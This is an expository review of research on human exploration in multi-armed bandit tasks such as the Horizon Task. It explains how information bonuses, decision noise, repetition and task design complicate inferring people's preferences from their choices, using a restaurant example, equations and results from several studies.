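Outside the laboratory, an item that is unfamiliar to one person is usually unfamiliar to most others too. When a restaurant first adds eel to its menu, hardly any of its customers have tasted the dish there, so nearly everyone's bonus favours the eel. If 1,000 visitors with the illustrative values each made one choice, the observer would estimate that they liked eel 2 points more than soup, with a margin of error of about half a point, even though they would all expect it to be 4 points worse. A larger sample would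 narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

The bonuses would cancel if exposure were unrelated to the dish, for instance if as many customers knew only the eel as knew only the soup. They would also cancel for someone who knew nothing about any of the dishes, but that person's choices would reflect guesses from the menu. A bonus for a new dish doesn't affect comparisons among old ones. Under the softmax rule, if the visitor knows the soup and the dumplings equally well, the odds between them depend only on those two dishes and the noise. An observer could therefore rank the old favourites correctly but place the new dish too high.

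The shrinkage from random exploration does not average out in this way, because extra noise pulls every estimated difference towards zero. It is most misleading when the observer compares people or occasions with different amounts of noise. For example, visitors at the start of a long stay will seem to care less about food than visitors who are about to leave.

This could distort comparisons between people. Smith and colleagues also gave participants short puzzles with an obvious but wrong answer, which measure whether people stop to reflect. People who did better on the puzzles tended to have a larger bonus in H6 (correlation 0.17) and less decision noise in both horizons. An observer whose model has one noise level and no bonus would conclude that reflective people liked unfamiliar machines more and had stronger preferences in general, although everyone was playing for the same points.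 The correlations are weak, so the errors for individuals would be much less predictable than this suggests.

### Early and late choices in one game

Observers often count how many times someone chose each option. The earlier [1 3] game shows what goes into such a count. The left machine has paid 52 points once, and the right machine has paid 57, 60 and 63. Suppose a student has six free choices and doesn't know the machines' true averages, which are 48 on the left and 60 on the right.

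The student first tries the left machine to learn more about it, and gets 45 points. They switch to the right machine and get 61. They then choose the left machine again, perhaps by chance, and get 50. By now the left machine has averaged 49 points and the right one about 60, and the student plays the right machine for the rest of the game. In total, they choose the left machine twice and the right machine four times. An observer with σ₀ = 4 infers that the right machine is better by 4 × log(4/2), or 2.8 points, when the true difference is 12.

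Now suppose that another game begins with the same four payoffs, but the left machine's true average is 64. The student again tries it first, for the same reason, and gets 66 points. A second try pays 65, which brings its average to 61, and the student stays with it to the end, choosing it all six times. A larger difference between the machines always makes this record more likely, so no finite difference fits it best. Judged by total counts, the true difference of 4 points looks far bigger than a 12-point one.

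The student made the same first choice in both games, so the observer can't use it to predict which machine the student will end up preferring, but can use the later choices. This suggests that an observer should ignore early choices, and there is some evidence that doing so would help. Zajkowski and colleagues found that over the six free choices, people became less likely to pick the less familiar machine and also less likely to pick the one with the lower average, though the two tendencies are hard to tell apart in the later choices.

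Ignoring early choices can also mislead an observer. A student who gets an unlucky payoff on their first try of the left machine may never return to it, even if it is the better one. Their late choices will then reflect a mistaken belief about the machines. Late choices also give little information about how much better an option is, since someone who is sure it is better may choose it every time, whether its advantage is 4 points or 30. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this for learners whose average regret shrinks towards zero. An observer can find out which option is best for such a learner, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much better it is.

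### Why one horizon is not enough

Suppose an observer has an unlimited record of choices between eel and soup, all by people with six dinners left, and doesn't know which dishes they have tried. The record contains one useful number, the proportion who ordered eel. If it is 62 per cent, then

(Δ*R* + *A*) / σ = 0.5.

Even if the observer somehow knows that σ is 8, they can learn only that Δ*R* and *A* add up to 4. People might expect to like the eel 4 points more and have no bonus, 4 points less and have a bonus of 8, or 10 points less and have a bonus of 14. The observer can move any number of points from the bonus to a fixed liking for eel without changing any predicted choice.

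To separate the bonus from the liking for eel, the observer needs to compare choices about the same dish when people know more or less about it, or when they have more or less time to use what they learn. Adding more dishes doesn't solve the problem, because each one adds another unknown liking along with its own proportion of orders. Knowing that eel is the unfamiliar dish isn't enough either if it is unfamiliar in every recorded choice, because the bonus and the liking then always occur together.

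Varying the price can help with the noise. If the restaurant offers eel at several prices, the observer can work out σ in units of money from how sharply orders fall as the price rises. The price at which half the visitors order eel gives Δ*R* + *A* in the same units. This corrects the shrinkage, but the estimate still includes the bonus *A*, because visitors who want to find out about eel will pay extra to try it for the first time.

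The method also assumes that visitors weigh money and enjoyment in the same proportions at every horizon. Wang and Wilson show why this might fail. In their choice equation, halving the payoffs' influence has the same effect as doubling the bonus, the side bias and the noise. If visitors with many dinners left paid less attention to expected enjoyment but the same attention to price, the observer would still underestimate how much they cared about the food. But a drop in the payoffs' influence can't explain the whole change in the Tucson data, because the bonus was close to zero in H1 and doubling it would leave it close to zero, while the H6 bonus was 5.53 points.

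Response times have a similar limitation. Feng and colleagues found that people decide most slowly when the options seem about equally attractive. In the version of their drift diffusion model that best matches this pattern, decisions are slowest exactly where a person is equally likely to choose either option, and that point already includes the bonus. An observer can therefore use response times to help find out why choices are noisy, but not to distinguish a wish to learn about eel from a liking for it.

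### What could separate liking from the wish to learn

The most direct approach is to vary the horizon. Suppose the visitor from the first example would have no bonus and a noise of 4 on a last evening. They would order eel 27 per cent of the time, and the observer would correctly infer a difference of −4 points. The observer could then measure the noise at the longer horizon from choices between two equally familiar dishes whose difference the observer has already learned from last-evening orders. If that noise is 8, the 62 per cent of early orders that go to eel imply that Δ*R* + *A* is 4. Since Δ*R* is −4, the bonus *A* must be 8.

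Even without measuring the noise, the observer could sometimes tell from the change that a bonus was involved. Extra noise can move a proportion towards 50 per cent but not past it. If expected liking stays the same, noise alone could explain a rise from 28 to 45 per cent, but a rise from 28 to 55 per cent must involve a bonus.

This calculation assumes that people have no bonus on their last choice. That is roughly true of the Tucson average, but the H1 bonus had a standard deviation of 8.8 points. Among the students tested by Sadeghiyeh and colleagues, one chose the more informative machine in only 19 per cent of H1 games and another in 84 per cent. For people like these, the comparison gives only the change in the bonus. The rest of the bonus may come from their expectations about unfamiliar options, or from enjoying novelty or information for its own sake.

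Outside the laboratory, horizon and knowledge also tend to change together, because a visitor on the last evening has usually tried more of the menu. The observer could instead compare people on the second evening of a three-day stay with people on the second evening of a three-month stay. This comparison works only if the two groups have the same tastes and know equally little about the menu.

Information about past exposure would also help. If people who have never tasted eel order it more often than people who have, an exploration bonus could be the reason. But the comparison is fair only if having tried eel is unrelated to liking it, which is rarely true. Many people who have tried eel ordered it because they expected to like it, and they may keep ordering it because they do, which would hide the bonus.

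A restaurant could avoid this by giving random customers free samples, much as instructed trials control what players see in the Horizon Task. But a sample changes how much people expect to like a dish as well as how much they have left to learn about it. If the eel is worse than it sounds, customers who tasted it will order it less often, whether or not anyone has a bonus. Zajkowski and colleagues suggest that more instructed trials would weaken the influence of initial expectations, which are easy to confuse with a bonus in the usual version of the task.

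Wang and Wilson gave people the same game twice without telling them. If someone has a 62 per cent chance of choosing eel each time and the choices are independent, their two answers will differ in 47 per cent of such pairs. If the answers differ less often, something stable that the observer has left out is affecting the choice. That could be a liking for eel or a wish to learn about it, and this method can't tell which.

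A second order after the visitor has tasted the eel is better evidence of liking, because there is less left to learn. But the observer has to assume that one meal removed most of the bonus and that eating eel hasn't changed the visitor's taste for it, through boredom or habit. Observing such sequences may still be worthwhile, because *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) reports that people who are still learning can reveal distinctions between preferences that people with settled behaviour cannot. This benefit depends on treating them as learners, since the paper also finds that assuming fixed behaviour harms the inference.

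An observer who sees outcomes as well as choices can estimate what the learner currently expects. Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, describe the basic calculation for a task in which a choice either earns a reward or doesn't. Every option starts with a value of zero. After each choice, the value *x* of every option changes to

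*x* + α(β*u* − *x*),

where *u* is 1 if the person chose that option and received a reward, and 0 otherwise. The learning rate α sets how quickly values change, and β is the person's sensitivity to reward. The researcher looks for the α and β that make the observed choices most likely, and so recovers the values at each step.

This requires the researcher to have the right learning rule and starting values. The model has no separate noise term, so a low β could mean either that someone cares little about the reward or that they choose erratically. The basic model also has no information bonus, so a researcher would have to add one. The most serious difficulty outside the laboratory is that *u* has to measure what the outcome was worth to the learner. That is easy when the outcome is a number of points, but an observer in a restaurant can see that the visitor ate the eel, not how much they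 enjoyed it.

The observer could ask the visitor to rate the meal afterward. That rating should reflect little of the bonus, because the visitor has already learned what they could from tasting the dish. To use ratings, the observer must assume that people answer honestly and that a point on the rating scale means the same for eel as for soup. A single meal may also be unrepresentative. In the Horizon Task, one payoff typically differs from the machine's true average by several points, which is as large as many of the differences players are trying to detect. Only people who ordered the eel will rate it, so the ratings may be higher than a typical customer's would be.

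Ratings are most useful alongside orders. If most visitors choose eel over soup and then rate the eel 4 points lower, they may have ordered it to find out what it was like, or they may have expected it to be better than it was. The number of dinners they have left could help distinguish these explanations. Visitors who wrongly expected to like eel would be just as keen to order it for the first time on their last evening, but those who wanted to learn about it would no longer have a reason to try it.

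## Other bandit tasks, and whether they agree

An observer who wants to account for exploration in someone's choices might measure that person's information bonus once, in a laboratory game, and subtract it everywhere else. This would work only if people explored in much the same way across tasks.

### Safe and risky machines

The Horizon Task changes how long a player can use what they learn. Samuel Gershman, a psychologist at Harvard, designed a task that instead changes how much there is to learn. Players choose ten times between two slot machines and then move on to a new pair. Each machine is labeled safe or risky. A safe machine pays the same amount every time, while a risky machine's payoffs vary around a fixed average with a standard deviation of 4 points. Both kinds are equally good on average, so the label indicates only how quickly players can learn what a machine is worth.

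The analysis assumes that players learn like a Kalman filter, a standard rule for updating an estimate from noisy evidence. For each machine the filter keeps an estimated payoff, *Q*, and the standard deviation of its beliefs about that payoff, *s*. After the chosen machine pays *r* points, the filter changes them to

new *Q* = *Q* + α(*r* − *Q*) and new *s*² = (1 − α)*s*², with α = *s*² / (*s*² + τ²),

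where τ² is the variance of the machine's payoffs, 16 for a risky machine and practically zero for a safe one. Every machine starts with *Q* = 0 and *s* = 10. If a risky machine first pays 10 points, α is 0.86, so the estimate rises to 8.6 and *s* falls to 3.7. A second payoff reduces *s* to 2.7. With a safe machine, *s* drops almost to zero after one payoff.

Three quantities then go into a regression that predicts each choice. *V* is the difference in estimated payoff, *Q*(1) − *Q*(2). Relative uncertainty, RU, is *s*(1) − *s*(2). Total uncertainty, TU, is √(*s*(1)² + *s*(2)²). The formula is

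P(choose machine 1) = Φ(*w*₁*V* + *w*₂RU + *w*₃*V*/TU),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same shape as the logistic.

The second and third terms correspond to the two rules from the start of the report. A player who follows UCB, with a bonus of *c* points for each point of uncertainty, compares *Q*(1) + *c* *s*(1) with *Q*(2) + *c* *s*(2). The difference is *V* + *c*RU. If machine 1 is more uncertain, the player is indifferent when machine 1 trails by *c*RU points, so the whole choice curve moves sideways.

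Under Thompson sampling, the difference between the values drawn for the two machines averages *V* and has a standard deviation of TU, so the player picks machine 1 with probability Φ(*V*/TU). Plotted against *V*, this probability forms a curve that becomes flatter as TU grows but does not move sideways, because it is always 50 per cent when *V* is zero. If one of two risky machines looks 4 points better, the player picks it 78 per cent of the time after trying each machine once, and 85 per cent after trying each twice.

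Pairs with one safe and one risky machine therefore test for a sideways shift, and comparing two risky machines with two safe ones tests for a change in slope. *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration* (Gershman and Tzovaras, 2018) found both effects in 116 people. The first test showed no reliable change in slope, and the second showed no reliable sideways shift. The paper also compared regressions with different terms, using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is lower for a better model and penalizes extra terms. The payoff difference alone scored 13,493. Adding relative uncertainty lowered the score to 12,874, and also adding *V*/TU lowered it to 12,689. Pure Thompson sampling, with *V*/TU as the only term, scored far worse, at 17,262.

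Tomov and colleagues gave the task to 31 people and estimated *w*₁ at 0.166, *w*₂ at 0.175 and *w*₃ at 0.005. These coefficients imply a bonus of about one point for each point of relative uncertainty. If the player has already tried the safe machine, the risky machine gets a bonus of about 10.5 points before its first try, 3.9 after one try and 2.8 after two. The decision noise σ would be about 3.3 points after one or two tries of the risky machine.

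The coefficient for *V*/TU is small, but the term dominates the formula once a player has tried two safe machines, because TU is then almost zero. For any pair that includes a risky machine, the term makes hardly any difference. The fitted formula therefore mostly separates choices between two exactly known payoffs from all other choices. Thompson sampling implies that people's noise falls gradually as they learn about risky machines, and the fit is poor evidence for this. People may also learn less accurately when both machines are risky, as Gershman and Tzovaras note, and this too would flatten the curve.

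### Two uncertainties in the brain

Tomov and colleagues scanned the brains of 31 people as they played. Activity in the right rostrolateral prefrontal cortex rose with relative uncertainty but not detectably with total uncertainty. The right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex showed the opposite pattern. In the study by Zajkowski and colleagues, inhibiting the rostrolateral region, also called the frontopolar region, reduced the information bonus but did not change decision noise.

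The separation is not entirely clean. Tomov and colleagues took the two regions from an earlier study, and when they searched the whole brain, they did not find the first one after correcting for the number of places searched. In the second region, the effects of the two uncertainties did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.09). Estimates of total uncertainty decoded from the second region improved predictions of people's choices, lowering the BIC from 6,410 to 6,359, but estimates of relative uncertainty from the first region lowered it only to 6,407. Still, the scans and the stimulation experiment used quite different methods, and both link the same region to directed exploration.

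### Noisy payoffs and drifting payoffs

A preference for risky machines might be a taste for gambling. Because the game always lasts ten choices, researchers can't remove a constant taste for gambling by comparing short games with long ones. Fan, Gershman and Phelps (2023), in *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*, avoided the problem by making the payoffs of all machines equally noisy. Some machines had a stable average and others had an average that drifted from one choice to the next, and labels showed players which were which. In two experiments, with 501 and 484 people, players leaned towards the drifting machine, about which they were less certain.

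The results for random exploration are harder to interpret. In the first experiment, the coefficient for *V*/TU was clearly positive, which implies noisier choices when total uncertainty is high. But in both experiments, Fan and colleagues report a steeper choice curve for two fluctuating machines than for two stable ones, and they describe this as more random choice, although a steeper curve means less random choice. Either they swapped the labels, or people chose more consistently when both machines fluctuated.

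Both designs treat uncertainty as a single quantity. In *Not all uncertainty is alike*, Piray (2026) argues that the value of exploring depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Suppose the visitor is equally unsure about two restaurants. The first changes its chef every few months, but each chef cooks consistently. The second has had the same chef for years, but the cooking varies wildly from night to night. The visitor can predict the next meal from a single meal much better at the first restaurant than at the second. In Piray's terms, the first restaurant has high volatility and the second has high stochasticity.

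Suppose the visitor updates beliefs with a Kalman filter, and the beliefs about each restaurant start with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the quality of a meal varies by 4 points around the restaurant's current average, one dinner reduces the standard deviation to 3.7. If it varies by 20 points, one dinner reduces it only to 8.9. UCB gives the two restaurants the same bonus before the first dinner. After one dinner at each, it gives the erratic restaurant a much larger bonus, although the visitor would again learn little from another dinner there.

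Piray imagines that a player can give up an option for good in return for a fixed payment every round, and defines the exploration bonus as the smallest payment the player would accept minus the option's expected payoff. Piray proves that this bonus never rises with stochasticity. A player who sees clear payoffs could always add random noise to them and follow the plan of a player who sees noisy ones, so clear payoffs can't be worth less. The bonus also never falls with volatility. When payoffs drift, the player always has something new to learn, and can stay with an option that improves and abandon one that gets worse.

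In Piray's simulations with four options, ignoring this distinction increased regret. When the options differed mainly in stochasticity, average regret was 100 for UCB and 105 for Thompson sampling, compared with 85 for a player who never explored and 74 for a rule Piray derived to treat stochasticity and volatility differently. When the options differed mainly in volatility, never exploring did far worse, with a regret of 323, compared with 139 for UCB and 103 for Piray's rule.

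People have to work out whether disappointing meals come from a kitchen whose quality is changing (volatility) or one whose meals vary at random (stochasticity), and they may get it wrong. Piray simulated a player who mistakes stochasticity for volatility. This player explored the noisiest options 2.6 times as often as a player who could tell the two apart. An observer might mistake such a person's repeated visits to the erratic restaurant for a strong preference.

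According to Piray, nobody has yet tested these predictions in people. The preference for fluctuating machines in Fan and colleagues' experiments fits them, but it fits UCB equally well because the fluctuating machines were also more uncertain. The preference for risky machines in Gershman's task doesn't contradict the predictions either, since there is nothing more to learn about a safe machine after one try.

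The first choice in each pair of safe and risky machines would be more informative. The player is then equally uncertain about both, so UCB gives them equal bonuses. But the player learns more by trying the safe machine, so one who explores as Piray recommends should start there.

### Choosing in a hurry

Uncertainty also takes time to consider. Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, had 99 people choose among four options, 20 times in each of 40 rounds. In some rounds they could take as long as they liked, and in others they had 400 milliseconds per choice and earned nothing if they were late. The model gave each option a score of

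α(*m* + β*s*) + γ × (1 if the player chose it last time, otherwise 0),

where *m* is the expected payoff, *s* the uncertainty, β the bonus for each point of uncertainty and γ a tendency to repeat the last choice. Here α is the sensitivity to the options' values, so a lower α means noisier choices.

β fell from 0.26 with unlimited time to 0.16 under time pressure. People with unlimited time tended to try uncertain options around the third choice of a round, but this early exploration almost vanished when they had to hurry. Sensitivity α fell from 9.2 to 7.3, while the tendency to repeat rose from 1.58 to 1.91. Under pressure, people were also more likely to repeat a choice that had just given a low reward.

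The estimate of 0.26 points of bonus per point of uncertainty is about a quarter of the bonus implied by Tomov and colleagues' coefficients, which is in the same units. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ in several ways, but an observer who applied one study's bonus to the other would still be far off.

Time pressure can also mislead an observer by making people repeat their choices. A customer who orders the same soup at every rushed lunch will seem to like it more than one who tries several dishes over leisurely dinners, but some of that apparent preference is only repetition. The simple choice equation with an information bonus and noise does not include this tendency.

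### Why people seem to avoid uncertainty when payoffs drift

In a restless bandit, the options' payoffs keep changing whether or not the player chooses them. A machine that paid badly twenty choices ago may now be the best one, so the player has reason to keep checking. In *Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans*, Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues (2006) studied people playing four such machines, and their task became the standard version. They looked for an uncertainty bonus and did not find one.

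One possible reason is that the players overestimated how fast the payoffs changed, and so relied almost entirely on the latest payoff. To someone who thinks older payoffs are uninformative, all the machines except the last one they played are about equally unfamiliar. An uncertainty bonus would then make the other three machines more attractive by a similar amount, and a researcher could hardly distinguish that from a general tendency to switch.

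Later studies often found a negative bonus. In a six-option task from *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty* (Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts, 2011), payoffs jumped without warning. A model with an exploration bonus fitted people's choices worse than one without it, and a model in which people avoided poorly known options fitted best. *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More* (2012) reanalysed this task and found that a further term improved the fit markedly. People avoided options they had little evidence about but were drawn to options whose payoffs had probably just jumped. Similarly, a visitor might avoid unfamiliar restaurants but return to a familiar one under new management. If a model has only one term for uncertainty, that term's sign will depend on which influence is stronger in the task.

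Repetition can also make a bonus look negative. The machine someone has just played is usually the one they know best, so a person who repeats choices out of habit will appear to avoid uncertainty. *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making* (Chakroun and colleagues, 2020) therefore fitted models with separate terms for repetition and directed exploration, and found evidence of both. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* allowed for habits based on more than the last choice, and still found that people clearly favoured uncertain machines. *Signatures of Perseveration and Heuristic-Based Directed Exploration* (2025) also modelled repetition, and found mostly positive bonuses in a different task, in which each decision has two steps.

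A researcher may also misjudge what players expect. In the usual restless task, each machine's average payout tends to drift back towards 50 points. If a machine was worth 20 points when a player last tried it, an ideal learner would expect it to be worth about 28 after twenty more choices. A player who still expects 20 will be less keen to try it than the ideal learner. A model that assumes the ideal learner's estimate can explain this reluctance only as a dislike of uncertainty, because uncertainty about the machine has also grown since the player last tried it.

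So the negative bonus is partly due to how the choices were modelled, and the positive estimates from models that include repetition seem more trustworthy. But the negative and positive estimates both come from the same kind of game, and an observer who doesn't know someone's habits and memory could easily get the sign of the bonus wrong.

### The same people in three tasks

These comparisons involve different people as well as different tasks. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, gave the same people three tasks: the Horizon Task, a two-armed task based on Fan and colleagues' task but with unlabelled machines, and a restless bandit with four machines and 200 choices. Of 357 people recruited online, 236 passed the attention and performance checks. Six weeks later, 175 of them repeated everything and passed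 the checks again. Each session also included three working memory tests and five questionnaires, about curiosity, openness, anxiety, depression and mood.

Witte and colleagues first checked whether their models could recover known parameter values. They simulated choices from each person's fitted parameters, refitted the models to those choices, and compared the two sets of estimates. The models recovered the parameters reasonably well, though less well in the Horizon Task. In the two-armed task, the weights for *V* and *V*/TU traded off against each other (correlation −0.79), so neither was easy to interpret on its own.

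Most group-average results held up after six weeks. In the Horizon Task, the tendency to choose the more informative machine increased with the horizon in both sessions. The weight on the payoff difference, which reflects decision noise, changed with the horizon only in the first session. In both sessions, the same people had a positive bonus in the two-armed task and a negative one in the restless bandit.

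In the restless bandit, the weight on uncertainty was −0.41 in the first session and the weight on expected payoff was 0.15. If both quantities are in points, as the model's formula suggests, each point of uncertainty reduced a machine's appeal as much as a loss of about 2.7 points of expected payoff. The model has no term for repetition, so habit may account for some of this apparent avoidance of uncertainty. In simulations of the task, players who sought out uncertain machines earned considerably more than those who avoided them.

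For an observer who wants to correct one person's choices, it matters more whether individuals kept their positions relative to each other. Witte and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if the differences between people stay exactly the same and about 0 if a person's first score doesn't help predict their second.

| Task | Weight on payoff difference, after six weeks | Directed exploration, after six weeks |
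|---|---|---|
| Horizon Task | 0.105 | 0.300 |
| Two-armed task | 0.473 | 0.511 |
| Restless bandit | 0.471 | 0.513 |

The figures for the Horizon Task are so low partly because they are for the change between H1 and H6. Subtracting one measurement from another removes much of what distinguishes people but keeps the errors of both. Suppose the H1 and H6 bonuses each have a reliability of 0.7, vary equally among people and correlate at 0.6. The reliability of their difference is then (0.7 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or 0.25. The comparison between H1 and H6, which separates directed exploration from a constant taste for the unfamiliar, is therefore a poor way to measure individuals.

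Agreement between the tasks was weaker still. The correlation for directed exploration was 0.39 between the two-armed task and the restless bandit, and 0.12 and 0.17 between the Horizon Task and the other two. Some correlations for the weight on the payoff difference were negative.

### Simpler models and working memory

Witte and colleagues then simplified the models. They dropped *V*/TU from the two-armed task and, in the Horizon Task, used only the long games instead of the difference between long and short games. The reliability of the Horizon Task's weight on the payoff difference rose from 0.105 to 0.610. Agreement between tasks on this weight also improved, enough to extract a common factor, a single score for what the three tasks share. This factor was quite stable over six weeks, with a correlation of 0.78.

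The simpler models helped much less with directed exploration. Its reliability in the Horizon Task fell to 0.183, and its agreement across tasks stayed about the same. The common factor for directed exploration depended mostly on the restless bandit, which had a loading of 0.89, compared with 0.44 for the two-armed task and 0.14 for the Horizon Task. A model that included both common factors worked only with the data from the second session. In those data, two separate factors fitted much better than one, which supports treating noise and the pull towards uncertainty as distinct.

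In the long Horizon games (H6), the average bonus was barely above zero in the first session and indistinguishable from zero in the second. It was higher than in the short games (H1) because players who avoided the less familiar machine in short games stopped avoiding it in long ones. By contrast, the people Smith and colleagues tested in Tucson had almost no bonus in short games and a clear one in long games.

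The design may explain this difference. Witte and colleagues checked whether trying the less familiar machine once, at the first free choice of a long game, could change which machine looked better. With their payoffs it never did, so a player had nothing to gain from exploring. With the payoffs that Zajkowski and colleagues used, it changed which machine looked better in 12.5 per cent of games, and improved the answer in about 9 per cent. Witte and colleagues' version also had only 80 games and hid earlier payoffs, so players had to remember them.

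Memory could affect the results in all three tasks. Working memory correlated at 0.37 with the common factor for the weight on payoffs and at 0.16 with the factor for directed exploration. Some people whose choices look noisy may have forgotten what the machines paid.

Neither factor was reliably related to self-reported curiosity or openness, or to anxiety, depression or mood. In the experiments by Fan and colleagues, people with more physical symptoms of anxiety had shown less directed exploration. Working memory might explain some findings of this kind, since people with more symptoms of anxiety and depression tended to score lower on the memory tests. In any case, an observer could not use a personality questionnaire in place of a measured bonus.

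### More kinds of exploration task

Anvari, Billinger and colleagues (2024) compared a wider range of tasks in *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures*. Their study was a registered report, meaning that a journal accepted the plan before they collected the data, so the results couldn't influence whether the study was published. They tested 678 people on eleven measures of exploration, seven from behavioural tasks and four from questionnaires, and retested 254 of the participants after a month.

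People were fairly consistent within a task. In a bandit task, the rate at which they switched between options correlated at 0.51 over the month. But most of the behavioural measures were only weakly related to each other or to the questionnaires, and in the best statistical model each task measured something different. Anvari and colleagues suggest that earlier studies disagreed because their samples were small. Exploration in one pair of tasks correlated at −0.33 among 56 people in an earlier study, but at 0.44 among 38 people in their own pilot.

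Witte and colleagues found more agreement on switching. Switching rates in their three bandit tasks correlated at 0.36 to 0.49 and were more stable over time than any of the original model parameters. Their tasks were more alike than those of Anvari and colleagues, which included problems such as deciding when to stop searching. Someone who explores restaurants may not search for a job in the same way. A switching rate still can't replace the information bonus, because people also switch when they are disappointed, distracted or choosing at random.

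### Subtracting a bonus measured elsewhere

Suppose an observer measures a person's bonus in one setting and wants to correct that person's choices in another. The observer knows the average bonus in each setting, and bonuses have the same standard deviation across people in both. If the observer corrects for the new setting's average bonus, the typical error is one standard deviation. If the observer instead assumes that the person's bonus is as far above or below average as it was in the first setting, the typical error is √(2(1 − *r*)) standard deviations, where *r* is the correlation between people's bonuses in the two settings.

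The individual correction is better than subtracting the average only if *r* is above 0.5. The highest correlation that Witte and colleagues found for directed exploration across tasks was 0.39. At that value, the individual correction makes the error 10 per cent larger than subtracting the average does. At 0.12, it makes the error a third larger. Even when the same Horizon Task was repeated six weeks later, the reliability was 0.30, so the error would be 18 per cent larger.

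A more careful observer would assume that people are closer to the average in the new setting than they were in the first. The best such adjustment reduces the error to √(1 − *r*²) standard deviations, or 0.92 when *r* is 0.39. With the Tucson study's spread of 11.3 points, it would reduce a typical error from 11.3 points to 10.4.

Part of the problem is that a short game measures each person's bonus badly. The usual correction for measurement error divides the correlation between two tasks by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For the two-armed task and the restless bandit, this raises the correlation from 0.39 to about 0.76. For the Horizon Task and either of the others, the corrected correlation is only 0.3 to 0.4. These rough estimates suggest that much longer testing could reveal a tendency that some bandit tasks share.

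Longer testing would not tell the observer what average bonus to use in a new setting. The people in Witte and colleagues' study had a positive average bonus in one game and a negative one in another on the same day. An observer who carried the first bonus over to the second game would correct in the wrong direction, even for someone whose position relative to other people never changed. The observer would have to estimate the bonus in the setting where people make the choices.

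## How random is random exploration?

The noise in a choice formula is whatever the formula fails to explain. Suppose a regular customer who knows both dishes orders soup on every cold evening and eel on every warm one. If half the evenings are cold, an observer who ignores the weather will see an even split and conclude that the customer has no preference between the dishes. Recording the temperature would reveal a strong preference in each kind of weather.

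Random exploration could hide something similar. Researchers call the extra variability in long games random because their formula can't predict it. A better formula could recover some information about what people want if this variability follows a rule, but if it is due to chance, an observer can only compensate by collecting more choices.

### Playing the same game twice

Wang and Wilson looked for such rules by secretly repeating games. Eighty students at the University of Arizona played a version of the Horizon Task in which each set of four instructed trials appeared in two games several minutes apart, with the same payoffs in the same order. The students completed 65 such pairs on average. The analysis excludes 15 students who did not clearly beat chance on the last choice of long games, but including them did not change the main results.

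If the payoffs on the screen fully determine a student's choice, the student will choose the same machine both times. This is true even of a peculiar rule, such as avoiding any machine that has ever paid less than 40 points. Now suppose that chance alone explains why students sometimes pick the machine with the lower observed average, and that they do so with probability *p* in each game. They pick it in both games with probability *p*² and pick the other machine in both with probability (1 − *p*)². The probability that their two choices differ is therefore

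1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 20 per cent, the choices should differ in 32 per cent of pairs.

Because *p* is higher when the averages are close, Wang and Wilson applied the formula separately to each payoff difference and each type of game, then averaged the results. Suppose a student plays equal numbers of easy and hard games, and picks the worse-looking machine in 10 per cent of the easy ones and 40 per cent of the hard ones. If those choices are purely random, they will differ in 18 per cent of the easy pairs and 48 per cent of the hard pairs, or 33 per cent overall. Applying the formula to the student's overall rate of 25 per cent would give 37.5 per cent, so even a purely random chooser would look more consistent than expected by chance.

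The students were more consistent than chance predicts, in both horizons and in both [1 3] and [2 2] games (*p* ≤ 0.003 in each comparison). So they were responding to something in the payoffs that the usual formula omits. But they also contradicted themselves often, and more often in H6 than in H1. A fixed response to the payoffs can't explain that increase.

To estimate how much each source contributes, Wang and Wilson split the noise term of the choice equation in two:

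Δ*Q* = Δ*R* + *A*Δ*I* + *b* + *n*(det) + *n*(ran).

The deterministic part of the noise, *n*(det), has the same value in both versions of a game, while the random part, *n*(ran), takes a new value each time. *n*(det) accounted for 14 per cent of the noise variance, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 29 per cent.

The true deterministic share is probably higher. When Wang and Wilson simulated choices with known amounts of noise, their method recovered only 68 per cent of the standard deviation of the deterministic part. Correcting for this would raise the share to roughly 26 per cent. The method also counts a cause as random if it differs between the two games, even if it follows a strict rule. Such causes include where a student looked, whether they were fidgeting and what they remembered from the previous game. In the restaurant example, the weather would be another if one evening was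 cold and the other warm.

An observer who worked out every fixed response to the payoffs would reduce the noise only a little. Removing 14 per cent of the variance lowers a noise of 8 points to 7.4, and removing 29 per cent lowers it to 6.7. The reduction could be larger outside the laboratory, because slot machines differ only in their payoffs and their position on the screen, while dishes differ in many ways that an observer's formula may omit.

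With repeated choices, an observer can at least detect that a model is missing something. When Wang and Wilson deliberately left the information bonus out of their model, the estimate of deterministic noise rose and the estimate of random noise stayed the same.

### Looking for hidden rules with neural networks

A more flexible model might capture rules that the logistic formula can't express. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, tried this with pooled data from 1,392 people aged 10 to 74, who played 169,376 games of the Horizon Task. The pool includes the original Princeton data and data from the Tucson, discounting and ageing studies, so it is not an independent test of the earlier findings, but it does show that the average effects are robust in a large sample. The information bonus rose with the horizon (*t*(1389) = 15.74), and so did decision noise in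 both [2 2] games (*t*(1389) = 14.97) and [1 3] games (*t*(1267) = 12.25).

Neural networks can learn very complicated relationships from examples. Luo and colleagues trained seven kinds of network to predict the first free choice from the instructed choices and payoffs, the horizon and the type of game, then tested them on games left out of the training. If the extra variability in H6 followed a rule that the logistic formula doesn't capture, the networks should improve on the formula most in H6 games, and the difference in accuracy between the horizons should shrink. The table shows the percentage of choices each approach predicted correctly, with the networks' results averaged over the seven kinds. The differences come from unrounded figures.

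| Model | H1 | H6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic formula, same for everyone | 80.7 | 73.2 | 7.5 |
| Networks, not told who is playing | 81.1 | 73.1 | 8.0 |
| Logistic formula, fitted to each person | 79.9 | 73.7 | 6.1 |
| Networks, told who is playing | 81.9 | 75.9 | 6.0 |
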